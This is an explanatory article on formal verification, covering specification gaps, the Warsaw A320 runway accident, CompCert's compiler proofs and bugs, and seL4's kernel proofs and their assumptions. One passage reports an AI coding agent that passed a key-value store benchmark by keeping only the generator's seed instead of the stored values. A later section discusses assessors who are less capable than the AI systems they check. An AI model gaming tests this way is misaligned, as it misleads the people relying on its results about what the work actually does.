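# The gap between formally verified properties and the hazards that matter

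## What a proof covers and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a chip or a model of some larger system meets its specification, a precise written statement of how it must behave. Engineers write the specification in a formal language, which has exact rules of grammar and meaning, so that a machine can check whether one claim follows from another. *What can we expect from program verification?* (Michael Jackson, 2006) traces the idea to Alan Turing in the middle of the last century. Engineers now apply it mostly where bugs cost a lot, as in compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and chips.

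A person or an AI system often writes the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. A small part of that program, called the proof checker or kernel, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. In model checking, software instead searches all the states of a finite model for one that breaks the property. A proof that code does exactly what its specification says establishes functional correctness, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "correct", roughly "no bugs". *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, attributes much of the confusion about verified software to people mixing up the two senses.

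A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. A proof covers every pair in one argument by treating the two numbers as arbitrary. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, computer scientists at Berkeley, use the term "evaluation gap" for the room that testing leaves for undetected violations (*Reality Is the Final Verifier*, 2026). A sound proof closes that gap for every run of the program that the proof's assumptions allow, provided the proof checker is correct.

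### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a verified sorting routine and specifies that, for any input list, the output list is in ascending order. Formally, for all positions i < j in the output, the item at i is no larger than the item at j.

A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies the property, because an empty list has no pair of positions that could be out of order. The proof takes one line, and the proof checker correctly accepts it.

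A sorting specification can rule out wrong outputs by requiring the output to be in ascending order and to contain each value exactly as many times as the input does. Weaker conditions allow wrong outputs. If the output only has to be ascending and as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If every item in the output must also occur in the input, the program can still turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. Matching the counts makes the output a rearrangement of the input, and a list of numbers has only one ascending rearrangement, so the full specification determines the output. It doesn't limit the running time, however. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the ascending one also satisfies it, and twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

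Real specifications have the same weakness. Computer Things describes several verified versions of leftpad, a small routine that pads text on the left until it reaches a given width. The proofs cover the text's length as the programming language counts it, but users care about how many columns it fills on the screen, and the two numbers differ for some Hebrew characters with accents. Nobody proved that the padded text fills the right number of columns, partly because the core Unicode standard is 1,243 pages long and partly because it is hard to define mathematically what it means for text to look aligned.

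### From the specification to the world

Jackson borrows the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's image of the specification as a firewall. It separates the mathematical question of whether a program satisfies the specification from the non-mathematical question of whether people would like to have a program that does.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a zoo turnstile to show how a requirement differs from what a computer can detect and control. A requirement is a statement that people want to be true in the world, and the zoo's requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The computer controlling the turnstile can't directly detect entries. It receives one signal when a visitor pushes the barrier and another when a coin drops, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it can't make anyone pay.

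Jackson and Zave looked for facts about the zoo's turnstile that hold whatever the computer does. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never exceed pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping keeps pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. From these facts they derived a specification that mentions only signals the computer can send or receive. The computer must never unlock the barrier while pushes equal coins, and it must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of a push that uses up the last coin. Pushes then never exceed coins, so entries never exceed coins either, as the zoo required.

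The general scheme has two steps. P stands for the program, S for the specification, W for the assumptions about the environment (E in the 1995 paper), and R for the requirement.

1. P satisfies S.
2. S and W together imply R.

If both steps hold and W is true, R holds. In a formal proof, W is called the environment model, and it consists of the formal assumptions about everything outside the proved part, including hardware, users, weather and attackers.

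A proof of a program usually covers only the first step. The division of labour encourages this, because a specification, as defined in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), gives the programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. The second step can also be done in a proof assistant, as Jackson recommended in 2006, but no proof assistant can find out whether W is true. If the damper leaks and two pushes come half a second apart, a controller that locks after 700 milliseconds meets its specification but lets someone in without paying.

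Jackson doubts that any formal description of a physical environment can be complete. The description's terms have unclear boundaries, engineers must approximate continuous quantities, the list of factors that might matter is endless, and effects that are negligible individually can matter in combination. For example, two motors in a machine tool may each behave well under their own control rules, but starting both under full load can make the power supply fail. Jackson adapts Dijkstra's remark about testing to proofs about the physical world, writing that "logic can show only the presence of errors, never their absence".

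### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes how a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway in heavy rain. An A320 slows after landing partly by using ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards. Neither should operate in the air, so the aircraft's computers held both back until sensors indicated a landing. The spoilers needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing-gear legs, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both. The reversers needed the load on both legs, regardless of wheel speed.

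Other aircraft had reported windshear, so the crew came in about 20 knots fast, with a tailwind well over the permitted 10 knots. They banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg did not take enough load to register until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, because at that speed the wings were still carrying too much of the weight. Wheel speed did not satisfy the logic either, because the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water from the start. The wheel brakes, which also depended on wheel rotation, took about four seconds more to act. The crew had selected full reverse thrust and could not override the logic. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died.

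In the terms of the scheme:

- R: when the aircraft is on the runway and the crew asks for spoilers and reversers, they deploy, and in flight they never do.
- S: deploy them on request if, and only if, the load and wheel-speed conditions hold.
- W: the conditions hold if, and only if, the aircraft is on the runway.

The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and its braking devices responded as the logic prescribed. A proof that the software implemented S would have succeeded. W was false because the aircraft was on the runway and the sensors did not show it. Nothing suggests that they would also have made the opposite error and reported a landing in mid-air. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, following Jackson, suggests that the designers may have tacitly assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, which is not true during aquaplaning.

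How much of the accident this explains is debatable. The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause, since they could still have gone around, and listed the braking logic among the things that affected what the crew could do. Judging by its figures, the logic probably mattered a good deal. The aircraft would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop, and it had covered 755 metres between the right landing gear's contact and the left's. Looser conditions, however, would have made deployment in flight slightly more likely. The commission asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override instead.

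Van Lamsweerde's remedy is to suppose each assumption is false and look for something that would make it so. One car design releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioner also speeds up the engine, so the handbrake can release by itself on a hot day even though the derivation has no flaw.

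### Five places where a fault can lie

When a system with a proof behind it does harm, or could, the fault lies in one of five places.

- An unproved component. The running system depends on code, tools or hardware outside the proof, such as a library, a device driver or the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions. CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, are attempts to shrink this region. A lemma that the proof's writer told the proof assistant to take on trust belongs here too.
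- A false environment assumption. The program meets S, S and W do imply R, and W is untrue. Warsaw is the standard case.
- A wrong or weak specification. S allows behaviour that nobody wants, so R can fail even with every assumption true. The empty list is an example.
- A property that does not bear on the hazard. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft doing 72 knots with no runway left. A proof that the A320's braking software never divides by zero would have been true and worth having, and the aircraft would have hit the embankment all the same.
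- A faulty proof checker. The checker has a bug and accepts a proof with a hole in it. People worry about this a great deal, but according to Computer Things it is far rarer than any other way for verified code to go wrong.

A proof's trusted base is the code, tools, hardware and assumptions that must be right for the proof to apply to the real system. Unproved components, false environment assumptions and faulty checkers are faults in the trusted base. The other two are faults in the choice of what to prove, which even the most careful work on the trusted base won't fix.

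It can be hard to tell a wrong property from a wrong assumption. Several textbook proofs of binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, treated integers as unlimited. In many programming languages integers have a maximum, so on a very long list the sum of two positions overflows and the search fails. Computer Things classes this as a wrong property but concedes that it could equally be a wrong assumption. A workable rule is to check the assumptions first and blame the specification only if all of them were true. By that rule, the binary search proofs had a false environment assumption.

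Krentsel and colleagues, writing about AI coding agents, use broader categories. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what the people concerned want, so it includes both weak specifications and properties that miss the hazard. The model gap is the difference between the environment model and the real world, which includes false environment assumptions. They also count mistakes about how source code turns into deployed behaviour as part of the model gap, so it covers many unproved components. A faulty proof checker reopens the evaluation gap.

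The main example shows both gaps. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent reported about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The benchmark's values came from a predictable generator, so the agent's program kept only the generator's starting number and recreated each value on demand. The written requirements did not include the rule that a store must keep whatever its clients put in it (a requirement gap), and the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones (a model gap).

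They argue that nobody can certify either gap closed in an open, changing world, because any formal description of the world is itself a model and might leave something out. The exceptions are small, bounded cases. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 input pairs, and both gaps close if the only requirement is the right sum modulo 256. The gaps reopen if the adder's timing or power consumption also matters.

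### Safety cases, and an assessor weaker than the system

Because a proof alone settles so little, engineers in high-risk industries make it part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument is usually organized as a tree. The top is a claim such as "the aircraft can stop on the runways it uses", which is divided into narrower claims that together imply it. Each branch ends in a proof, a test result, a measurement or an unsupported assumption. An assessor, who may be a person or an organization, judges whether the argument holds. It is hard to decide how much confidence an assumption deserves.

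Proofs help when the system, or the proof itself, comes from an AI more capable than the assessor, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an assessor can rely on the result without being able to find or follow the proof. But the assessor must still read the specification, judge whether W is true and decide whether the property is relevant to the hazard. A more capable system may also be better at finding the equivalent of the empty list. Extra AI reviewers add little if they work from the same incomplete documents, as Krentsel and colleagues point out.

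An assessor in that position has reason to accept only claims small enough to check. The claim "This program never opens a network connection" can be specified in a few lines, an independently written checker can confirm the proof, and instruments can monitor the assumptions while the program runs. None of this is possible for "This program is harmless." At the zoo, the assessor could accept a proof that the controller locks within 760 milliseconds without understanding the controller, but would then need to send somebody to time the turnstile. The easier a claim is to check, the less directly it tends to address the hazard, so the rest of the safety case has to connect the two with ordinary evidence.

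## CompCert, a verified compiler

Programmers usually prove things about source code, but a processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. A compiler bug can silently turn a correct program into a wrong one (a miscompilation), and a proof about the source code then no longer applies to what runs. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved, in Rocq, that its main translation stages don't miscompile. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy started the project around 2005, and its first public release was in March 2008. CompCert now produces code for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors. That code runs about 10% slower than the output of GCC, a widely used open-source C compiler, at GCC's first level of optimization.

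### What the theorem covers

The main theorem relates a C program to the assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, that CompCert makes from it. Let Beh(source) be the set of behaviours that the C language allows for the program, and Beh(assembly) the set of behaviours that the processor's rules allow for the assembly code. In CompCert's *Module Complements*, a part of the published proof, the theorem comes to this:

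- If CompCert compiles the source without reporting an error, then for every b in Beh(assembly) there is a b′ in Beh(source) such that b improves on b′.
- b improves on b′ if the two are identical, or if b′ runs into undefined behaviour and b begins with everything that b′ did before that point.

If the C program can never run into undefined behaviour, the compiled program does only what the C program could have done, that is, Beh(assembly) ⊆ Beh(source).

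Undefined behaviour is the C standard's term for operations on which it places no requirement, such as reading through a null pointer or overflowing a signed integer. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds. CompCert's theorem does not cover what a program does after its first undefined behaviour, so someone must separately show that the source has none, usually with an analysis tool. The tool and CompCert must also use the same semantics for C. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports that Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the seL4 kernel, was not certain that the two would match for seL4 and preferred to check GCC's output directly.

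A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs, its accesses to "volatile" variables (memory that hardware may read or change, such as a sensor's register), and whether and how it terminates. It does not include running time or memory use. Compiled flight-control code can therefore satisfy the theorem and still give the right answer too late, so engineers need other evidence that it meets its deadlines.

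The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. A compiler that reported an error on every input would satisfy it, much as a program that always returns the empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only ordered output. CompCert accepts almost all of C, but a crash inside the compiler wouldn't contradict the proof.

### Which stages have a proof

| Stage | What happens | Proved? |
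|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program inserts header files and expands macros | No |
| Parsing | The program text becomes a syntax tree | Yes, apart from a "pre-parser" that picks out type names |
| Elaboration | CompCert annotates the tree with types and simplifies some constructs | No |
| Type checking | CompCert checks the resulting tree | Yes |
| Compilation proper | 15 passes, through 8 intermediate languages, produce a data structure for assembly code | Yes, including every optimization |
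| Expansion and printing | Some compound instructions become real ones, and CompCert writes everything out as text | No |
| Assembling and linking | External tools build the executable | No, but a commercial tool called Valex can check the result |

According to the CompCert project, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct. Preprocessing is not, partly because it has no mathematical specification.

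Each pass has its own proof. The developers define a relation between states of the pass's input program and states of its output program. They show that the starting states are related, and that whenever the input program takes a step, the output program can take steps that have the same observable effects and lead to a related state. The output program can therefore do whatever the input program does. The theorem requires the converse, that the output program does nothing else, which follows because assembly code is deterministic. The developers then combine the proofs for all the passes in sequence.

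### Six CPU-years of random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues independently tested CompCert's correctness. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with no undefined behaviour and only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was almost certainly wrong, since they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

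"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year study that reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was no exception at first. The team found six wrong-code bugs in its unproved front end, the stages before compilation proper. One affected a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC compiled it to return 0, which is the answer if −1 is read as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295.

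Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. A function with a large stack frame (the memory a function uses while it runs) needed an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the 16-bit field for that number cannot hold anything below −32,768. The Rocq model did not limit the field's width, so the proof covered an instruction that does not exist. The developers had relied on the assembler to reject such instructions, and it did, so the result was an error message rather than a wrong program.

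Yang and colleagues had found wrong-code bugs in the middle end, which optimizes the code, of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and could find no wrong-code errors in its development version. This is strong evidence for the proved passes, but it covers only part of the language, because Csmith could not yet generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers.

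Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through 2.1, and found that neither version generated wrong code. Leroy replied that Csmith had nevertheless been a great help with 64-bit integers, exposing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. Csmith still easily finds bugs in weak compilers. Regehr (March 2026) reported in *claude c compiler* that an unverified C compiler named after Anthropic's model Claude had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs.

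### Faults in the last stage

Monniaux and Boulmé examined each part of the trusted base of CompCert and of CompCert-KVX, a variant for another processor. Most of the bugs they list were in expansion and printing, which come after the last proved pass.

Some bugs were close to typing errors. The code that prints instructions is a long list with one case for each instruction, giving its name and the order of its operands. For some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third, CompCert printed the operands in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which inverts every bit of the result. Both outputs were valid assembly, so the assembler accepted them. The bugs lasted because compiled programs rarely use these instructions.

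The memory-copy bug was more serious. CompCert uses a single compound instruction to copy a block of memory, both when the programmer asks for a copy and when a program copies a structure. Unproved code later expands this instruction into loads and stores. The expansion depends on the size of the block and on which registers (small storage locations inside the processor) are involved. A faulty test for whether two of those registers were the same led CompCert to produce wrong code for 32-bit ARM, 64-bit ARM, PowerPC and RISC-V. Compilation, assembly and linking succeeded without a warning.

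The wrong lists of overwritten registers did no damage, but they show more about the limits of the proof. Many compound instructions use extra registers as scratch space. The Rocq model lists the registers that each instruction overwrites, but the code that expands the instruction is in a different file, and programmers have to keep the two consistent by hand. On both versions of ARM and on RISC-V, some lists left out registers that the expanded code overwrote. The compiled programs were still correct because CompCert never kept anything it needed later in those registers.

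But the missing registers included the one that holds a function's return address, where the program continues when the function finishes. Many compilers save time by not storing a copy of this address in functions that call no others. CompCert did so only on PowerPC, and only partly. If a developer had added the optimization for RISC-V or 64-bit ARM, Rocq would have accepted a complete correctness proof, because the register kept its value in the model. On a real processor, the function could have returned to the wrong place. This was a false environment assumption that was harmless only as long as no proof depended on it.

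The processor models have had errors of this sort. The release notes for *CompCert 3.5* (2019), from AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, list corrections to a rule about one PowerPC register and a rule about how x86 processors record the result of a floating-point comparison. In both cases the generated code was right, but "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that none of the problems they found were in the verified parts. They blame ordinary engineering trouble, such as too many cases and no systematic tests, and recommend testing each case and checking the processor model against real hardware. They also suspect that academics pay too much attention to other parts of the trusted base, such as the tool that translates CompCert from Rocq into a runnable program, where they found no bug that had led to wrong code.

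### Two files and a theorem about one

A bug in version 2.4 complicates the claim about verified parts, because an optimization with a finished proof produced wrong code. C programmers normally split a program into files, compile each separately and link the results. Until 2016, CompCert's theorem covered only programs in a single file. In *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues tried to extend the proof and found that the theorem they wanted was false for linked files.

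Their example has two files. The main file contains an integer x and declares a constant pointer, xptr, which the other file makes point to x. The program sets x to 1, writes 0 to x through xptr, and prints x + x. It should print 0, but with CompCert 2.4 it printed 2.

The optimization at fault was constant propagation, which replaces a variable with its value wherever the compiler can determine it. When CompCert compiled the main file, it found a constant pointer with no initial value. In a one-file program, such a pointer never gets a value, so it can't point to x. CompCert therefore assumed x was still 1 at the print statement and replaced x + x with 2. This reasoning was sound for whole programs, and its proof was correct, but users were linking files, so the assumption that the compiler could see the whole program was false.

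Extending the proof also exposed a false axiom, a statement that the developers had told Rocq to accept without proof. It concerned an unproved function that was supposed to ensure that programs did not redefine CompCert's helper routines for 64-bit arithmetic, but the function didn't check this. A program that redefined one of the helpers could convert 5.0 to an integer and print 3. The C standard reserves the helpers' names, so the program had undefined behaviour and CompCert was allowed to do anything with it, but Kang and colleagues still counted the false axiom as a bug.

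Version 2.5 fixed both bugs. CompCert now ignores the "constant" label on variables defined in another file, and a function proved correct in Rocq does the helper check. The extended proof took Kang and colleagues less than two person-months and made the Rocq development about 3% longer. CompCert's developers adopted this approach in version 2.7, released in June 2016. Under the current theorem, if CompCert compiles every file and the C files link into a whole program, then the assembly files also link, and the result preserves the program's behaviour.

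In CompCert's theorem, linking means joining formal descriptions of assembly code, but the real linker works on machine code. The theorem also doesn't cover files from other compilers, which usually include the C standard library. If a function compiled by another compiler leaves arbitrary bits in the upper half of a 64-bit register where CompCert's code expects zeros, the program can go wrong even though CompCert translated its own part correctly.

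### Proving more of the compiler

The developers have often responded to bugs by moving the affected code into the proved part. After the Csmith reports they did this for C's implicit conversions between integer types. According to the project news on CompCert's website, version 2.3 (2014) added a proved parser and version 2.5 (2015) added a proved type checker. Unproved code still handled bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.3* (2018) fixed wrong code that the compiler generated for unions (variables that share the same memory) containing several bit fields, and version 3.10 moved bit fields into the proved part in 2021.

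Bugs still turn up in the parts of CompCert that remain unverified. The 2024 release notes, reprinted by NewReleases, list fixes for a wrong instruction in the setup of stack frames on Windows and an error in printing the name of an ARM register. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) lists fixes for certain variable names that needed special marking in the assembly text and for an internal failure on ARM functions with many floating-point arguments.

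AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, released in February 2026, fixes a bug in the elaboration of switch statements, which choose a branch by comparing a value with a list of cases. CompCert had not been converting the cases to the type of the value. The release also fixes errors in the unproved code that evaluates constant expressions during compilation, and the use of unsupported address forms in volatile accesses on 64-bit ARM. AbsInt does not report whether any of these bugs produced a wrong executable.

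In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus, had qualified the compiler for a new on-board computer for the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. For the first time, the makers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for their choice of compiler.

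## seL4, a verified operating-system kernel

A program that CompCert has compiled correctly can still fail if the operating system lets another program overwrite its memory. The kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with full control of the processor and memory, is responsible for preventing this. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that its C code meets its specification. They completed the proof on 29 July 2009, making seL4 the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code.

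seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in mainstream operating systems. It is a microkernel, so device drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs outside it. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) estimates that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Even for seL4, the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The carmaker NIO has shipped electric cars with seL4 since 2024, and some defence systems use it.

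### The chain of proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, from the organization that looks after the kernel, describes several theorems that build on one another:

- Functional correctness: this theorem covers the C code, and it also rules out common bugs such as buffer overflows and null-pointer errors.
- Binary correctness: the machine code does what the C code does. The developers compile seL4 with GCC, and a separate set of tools proves that GCC's output matches the C code, whereas CompCert's developers proved things about the compiler itself.
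- Integrity: a program can't change data without authorization.
- Confidentiality: a program can't learn information without authorization.

Another theorem, availability, concerns programs that try to cut off each other's resources. The security theorems are about the specification, but functional correctness extends them to the C code, and binary correctness extends them to the machine code.

Programs in seL4 need a capability to use an object such as a block of memory. A capability is a token that gives its holder particular rights over that object. The theorems hold only if whoever sets up the system hands out capabilities sensibly. If two programs can write to each other's memory, the integrity theorem doesn't protect them from each other. The confidentiality theorem applies only between "domains", groups of programs that take turns on the processor, and not between programs in the same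 domain.

### Which kernels the proofs cover

seL4 runs on many processors and has many build options, and each theorem holds only for particular combinations. The table follows the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, with two proofs added that the verification company Proofcraft finished in 2026.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
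|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes, complete since 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with limits on each task's processor time | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

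In hypervisor mode, seL4 can run operating systems such as Linux inside virtual machines. None of the proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores at once, although most modern chips have several.

A small difference in settings can take a kernel outside the proofs. Until July 2026, one default setting for 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode differed between release builds and verification builds, so users who accepted the default got a kernel slightly different from the one with the proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the two now agree.

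### What the proofs assume

The developers list their assumptions in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- Assembly code. About 340 lines on Arm, and a similar number on other processors, handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. The proofs take them to be correct.
- Hardware. The processor and memory must behave as the formal model predicts. They don't if someone overclocks the chip, or uses the Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory by accessing nearby memory over and over.
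- Cache and address-translation management. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, and recent translations of program addresses into physical ones in a similar store. The kernel has to clear these at the right moments. The proofs assume that it does, and that clearing them has no effect on the kernel's own behaviour.
- Boot code. About 1,200 lines start the kernel and put it into a consistent initial state, which is where the proofs begin.
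- The kernel's own use of memory. The developers proved conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. Isabelle doesn't check that the list of conditions is complete, so this part depends on their judgement.
- Devices that write to memory directly. Disk controllers and network cards can often copy data into memory without going through the processor, and could overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that there are no such devices or that they behave.
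- Timing. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The assumption about devices matters in practice for systems such as LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 that can reuse Linux device drivers by running each one in a virtual machine. Heiser argues that such a driver can't compromise the rest of the system, partly because an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach, confines the device. But no verified configuration covers the IOMMU, so the proofs don't guarantee isolation that depends on it.

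The boot code may become easier to check. In *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (seL4 Foundation, 2026), Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, a company that builds on seL4, proposes moving decisions about memory and other resources from the kernel's boot code into a separate program that runs first. The kernel would then start from an explicit list of resources, making it easier to specify the initial state that the proofs need.

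### The defect record

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, through years of testing and use, and no integrity defects since the integrity proofs. Over the same period, the developers found defects in every class of unproved code, even in verified configurations, including faults in the boot code and in assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. The foundation described these defects as small.

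The word "small" is hard to defend after version 16.0.0, released on 22 July 2026, which fixed a bug that let a program crash the whole system. The developers rated the bug critical. It affected every earlier version of seL4 on 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, including the Sabre Lite configuration, the only one with every proof listed in the table.

A program uses a block of memory, called a frame, through an address that the processor looks up in a page table. If a program mapped a frame and then removed the page table, the address stopped working, but the program still held a capability that recorded it. The program could then request cache maintenance on the frame, such as clearing its data from the cache. The kernel didn't check whether the frame was still mapped, so the processor raised a fault while running kernel code, and the system crashed.

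The proofs didn't catch this because they assume that cache maintenance doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour. In the model the operation could never fail, so the kernel didn't need the check. The specification could also be blamed for not requiring the check, but the rule is to check assumptions first, so this counts as a false environment assumption. In March, Heiser had listed kernel crashes among the things verification rules out, subject to the proof's assumptions.

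Not every seL4 system was exposed. Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building systems from fixed components, don't give the components the capabilities needed for the attack. But a component with capabilities to unallocated memory could create threads that had the capabilities the attack needs.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* had already described a similar crash during cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm that affected only unverified configurations. The foundation also says its tests of unproved machine interfaces such as caching are fairly dense, yet the 32-bit bug was in every version before 16.0.0.

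Another bug concerned PAR_EL1, a register in which Arm processors report the result of an address translation. When seL4 in hypervisor mode switched between threads (running programs or parts of them), it didn't keep a separate value of this register for each thread. If the switch happened before a guest operating system had read its result, another guest could overwrite it. The developers rated the bug medium, as a limited loss of integrity. The bug also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the code that switches between threads is correct.

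The worst bug in the release affected only unverified configurations. On 64-bit x86 with hardware support for virtual machines, a malicious guest working with the program that managed it could make the kernel jump to an address of their choice and run their own code with the kernel's full powers. A hypervisor is supposed to prevent this kind of escape, but the x86 proof doesn't cover hypervisor mode.

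The foundation's count therefore still holds, because the developers attribute both faults that reached verified configurations to assumptions. But the count is their own, and it depends on what they classify as verified code and what they classify as an assumption.

### The audit for version 17.0.0

The next release, 17.0.0, came later in 2026. The developers fixed problems in unverified configurations and audited the unverified code in verified configurations. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues and recommended that users upgrade because some of the changes affect security. The announcement doesn't give the number of issues or their severity, and it attributes none of them to verified code.

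It is also unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic used its Claude models for this work. Anthropic does use them to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and by 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). seL4 was not among the projects in its published advisories.

Proofs greatly reduce the work of an audit like this. The foundation argues that publishing its assumptions lets people examine a few small, specific pieces of code instead of many thousands of lines. The same list is also useful to attackers, who have little reason to spend time on the verified code.

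### Mistakes in the specification

If the specification itself contains a mistake and the code follows it faithfully, the foundation's count of defects stays at zero.

One bug may have been of this sort. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual machine's timer registers. Alison Felizzi found the bug, and Ryan Barry of Proofcraft found it independently while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm. The release notes don't explain whether the specification had the same mistake. If it did, the functional correctness proof would still have succeeded, and the attempt to prove a security property would have exposed the mistake.

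As Heiser explains, the developers can get closer to a good specification by proving properties of it, as they did with integrity and confidentiality. They also test verified code to check whether the kernel does what they intended as well as what they specified.

Programmers who use seL4 learn what it does from its reference manual, but nobody has yet proved that its formal specification agrees with the manual. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison describes how researchers verified Microkit's main message loop by assuming that each kernel call had the effects the manual describes in English. No theorem about seL4 established those effects.

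The gap is hard to close for calls that wait. When a program calls `seL4_Recv` and no signal has arrived, the kernel suspends it until another program sends one. The proof has to combine the first call, the signal that ends the wait and every possible sequence of unrelated events between them, and show that none of those events disturbs anything the waiting program relies on. Sison, a researcher at UNSW Sydney, reports that his group has nearly finished such proofs for a few cases.

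### Leaks through timing

Roughly, the confidentiality theorem is that nothing a program in one domain does can change what a program in another domain observes, unless the system's configuration lets information flow between them. The theorem is true of the hardware model, but on a real processor programs can also observe how long operations take.

Suppose a malicious program, the Trojan, has access to a secret and wants to send it to a program in another domain, the spy. They share no memory and have no way to send each other messages, but they take turns on the same processor and so use the same cache. They can send one bit like this:

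1. The spy reads enough of its own memory to fill the cache.
2. In its turn, the Trojan reads a lot of its own memory to send a 1, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The spy reads its data again and measures how long this takes. Slow reads mean 1 and fast reads mean 0.

Neither program does anything that the kernel forbids. The model leaves out how long instructions take, so the spy's observations in the model are the same in both cases and the theorem holds. The proof assumes that the model includes every relevant channel, but the foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers kernel storage that one program could write and another could read, but not timing.

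This is a false environment assumption that the developers knew about and published. Someone who reads only that seL4 "provably enforces confidentiality" could still reasonably conclude that the Trojan can't send the secret.

Version 9.0.0 of seL4 added defences on x86 against Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that leak data by exploiting the ways processors speed up their work (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release*, 2018).

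### Proving time protection

The proposed remedy is time protection, in which the kernel keeps one domain's activity from affecting the timing of another. Sison credits the principle to Qian Ge and colleagues, who found that the kernel must either divide each piece of hardware state that affects speed, so that each domain has its own part, or reset it before the next domain's turn.

Cache colouring can divide the larger caches between domains. The physical address of a piece of data determines where in the cache it can go, so the kernel can give each domain memory that maps to a different part. The parts have fixed positions and equal sizes, which wastes memory.

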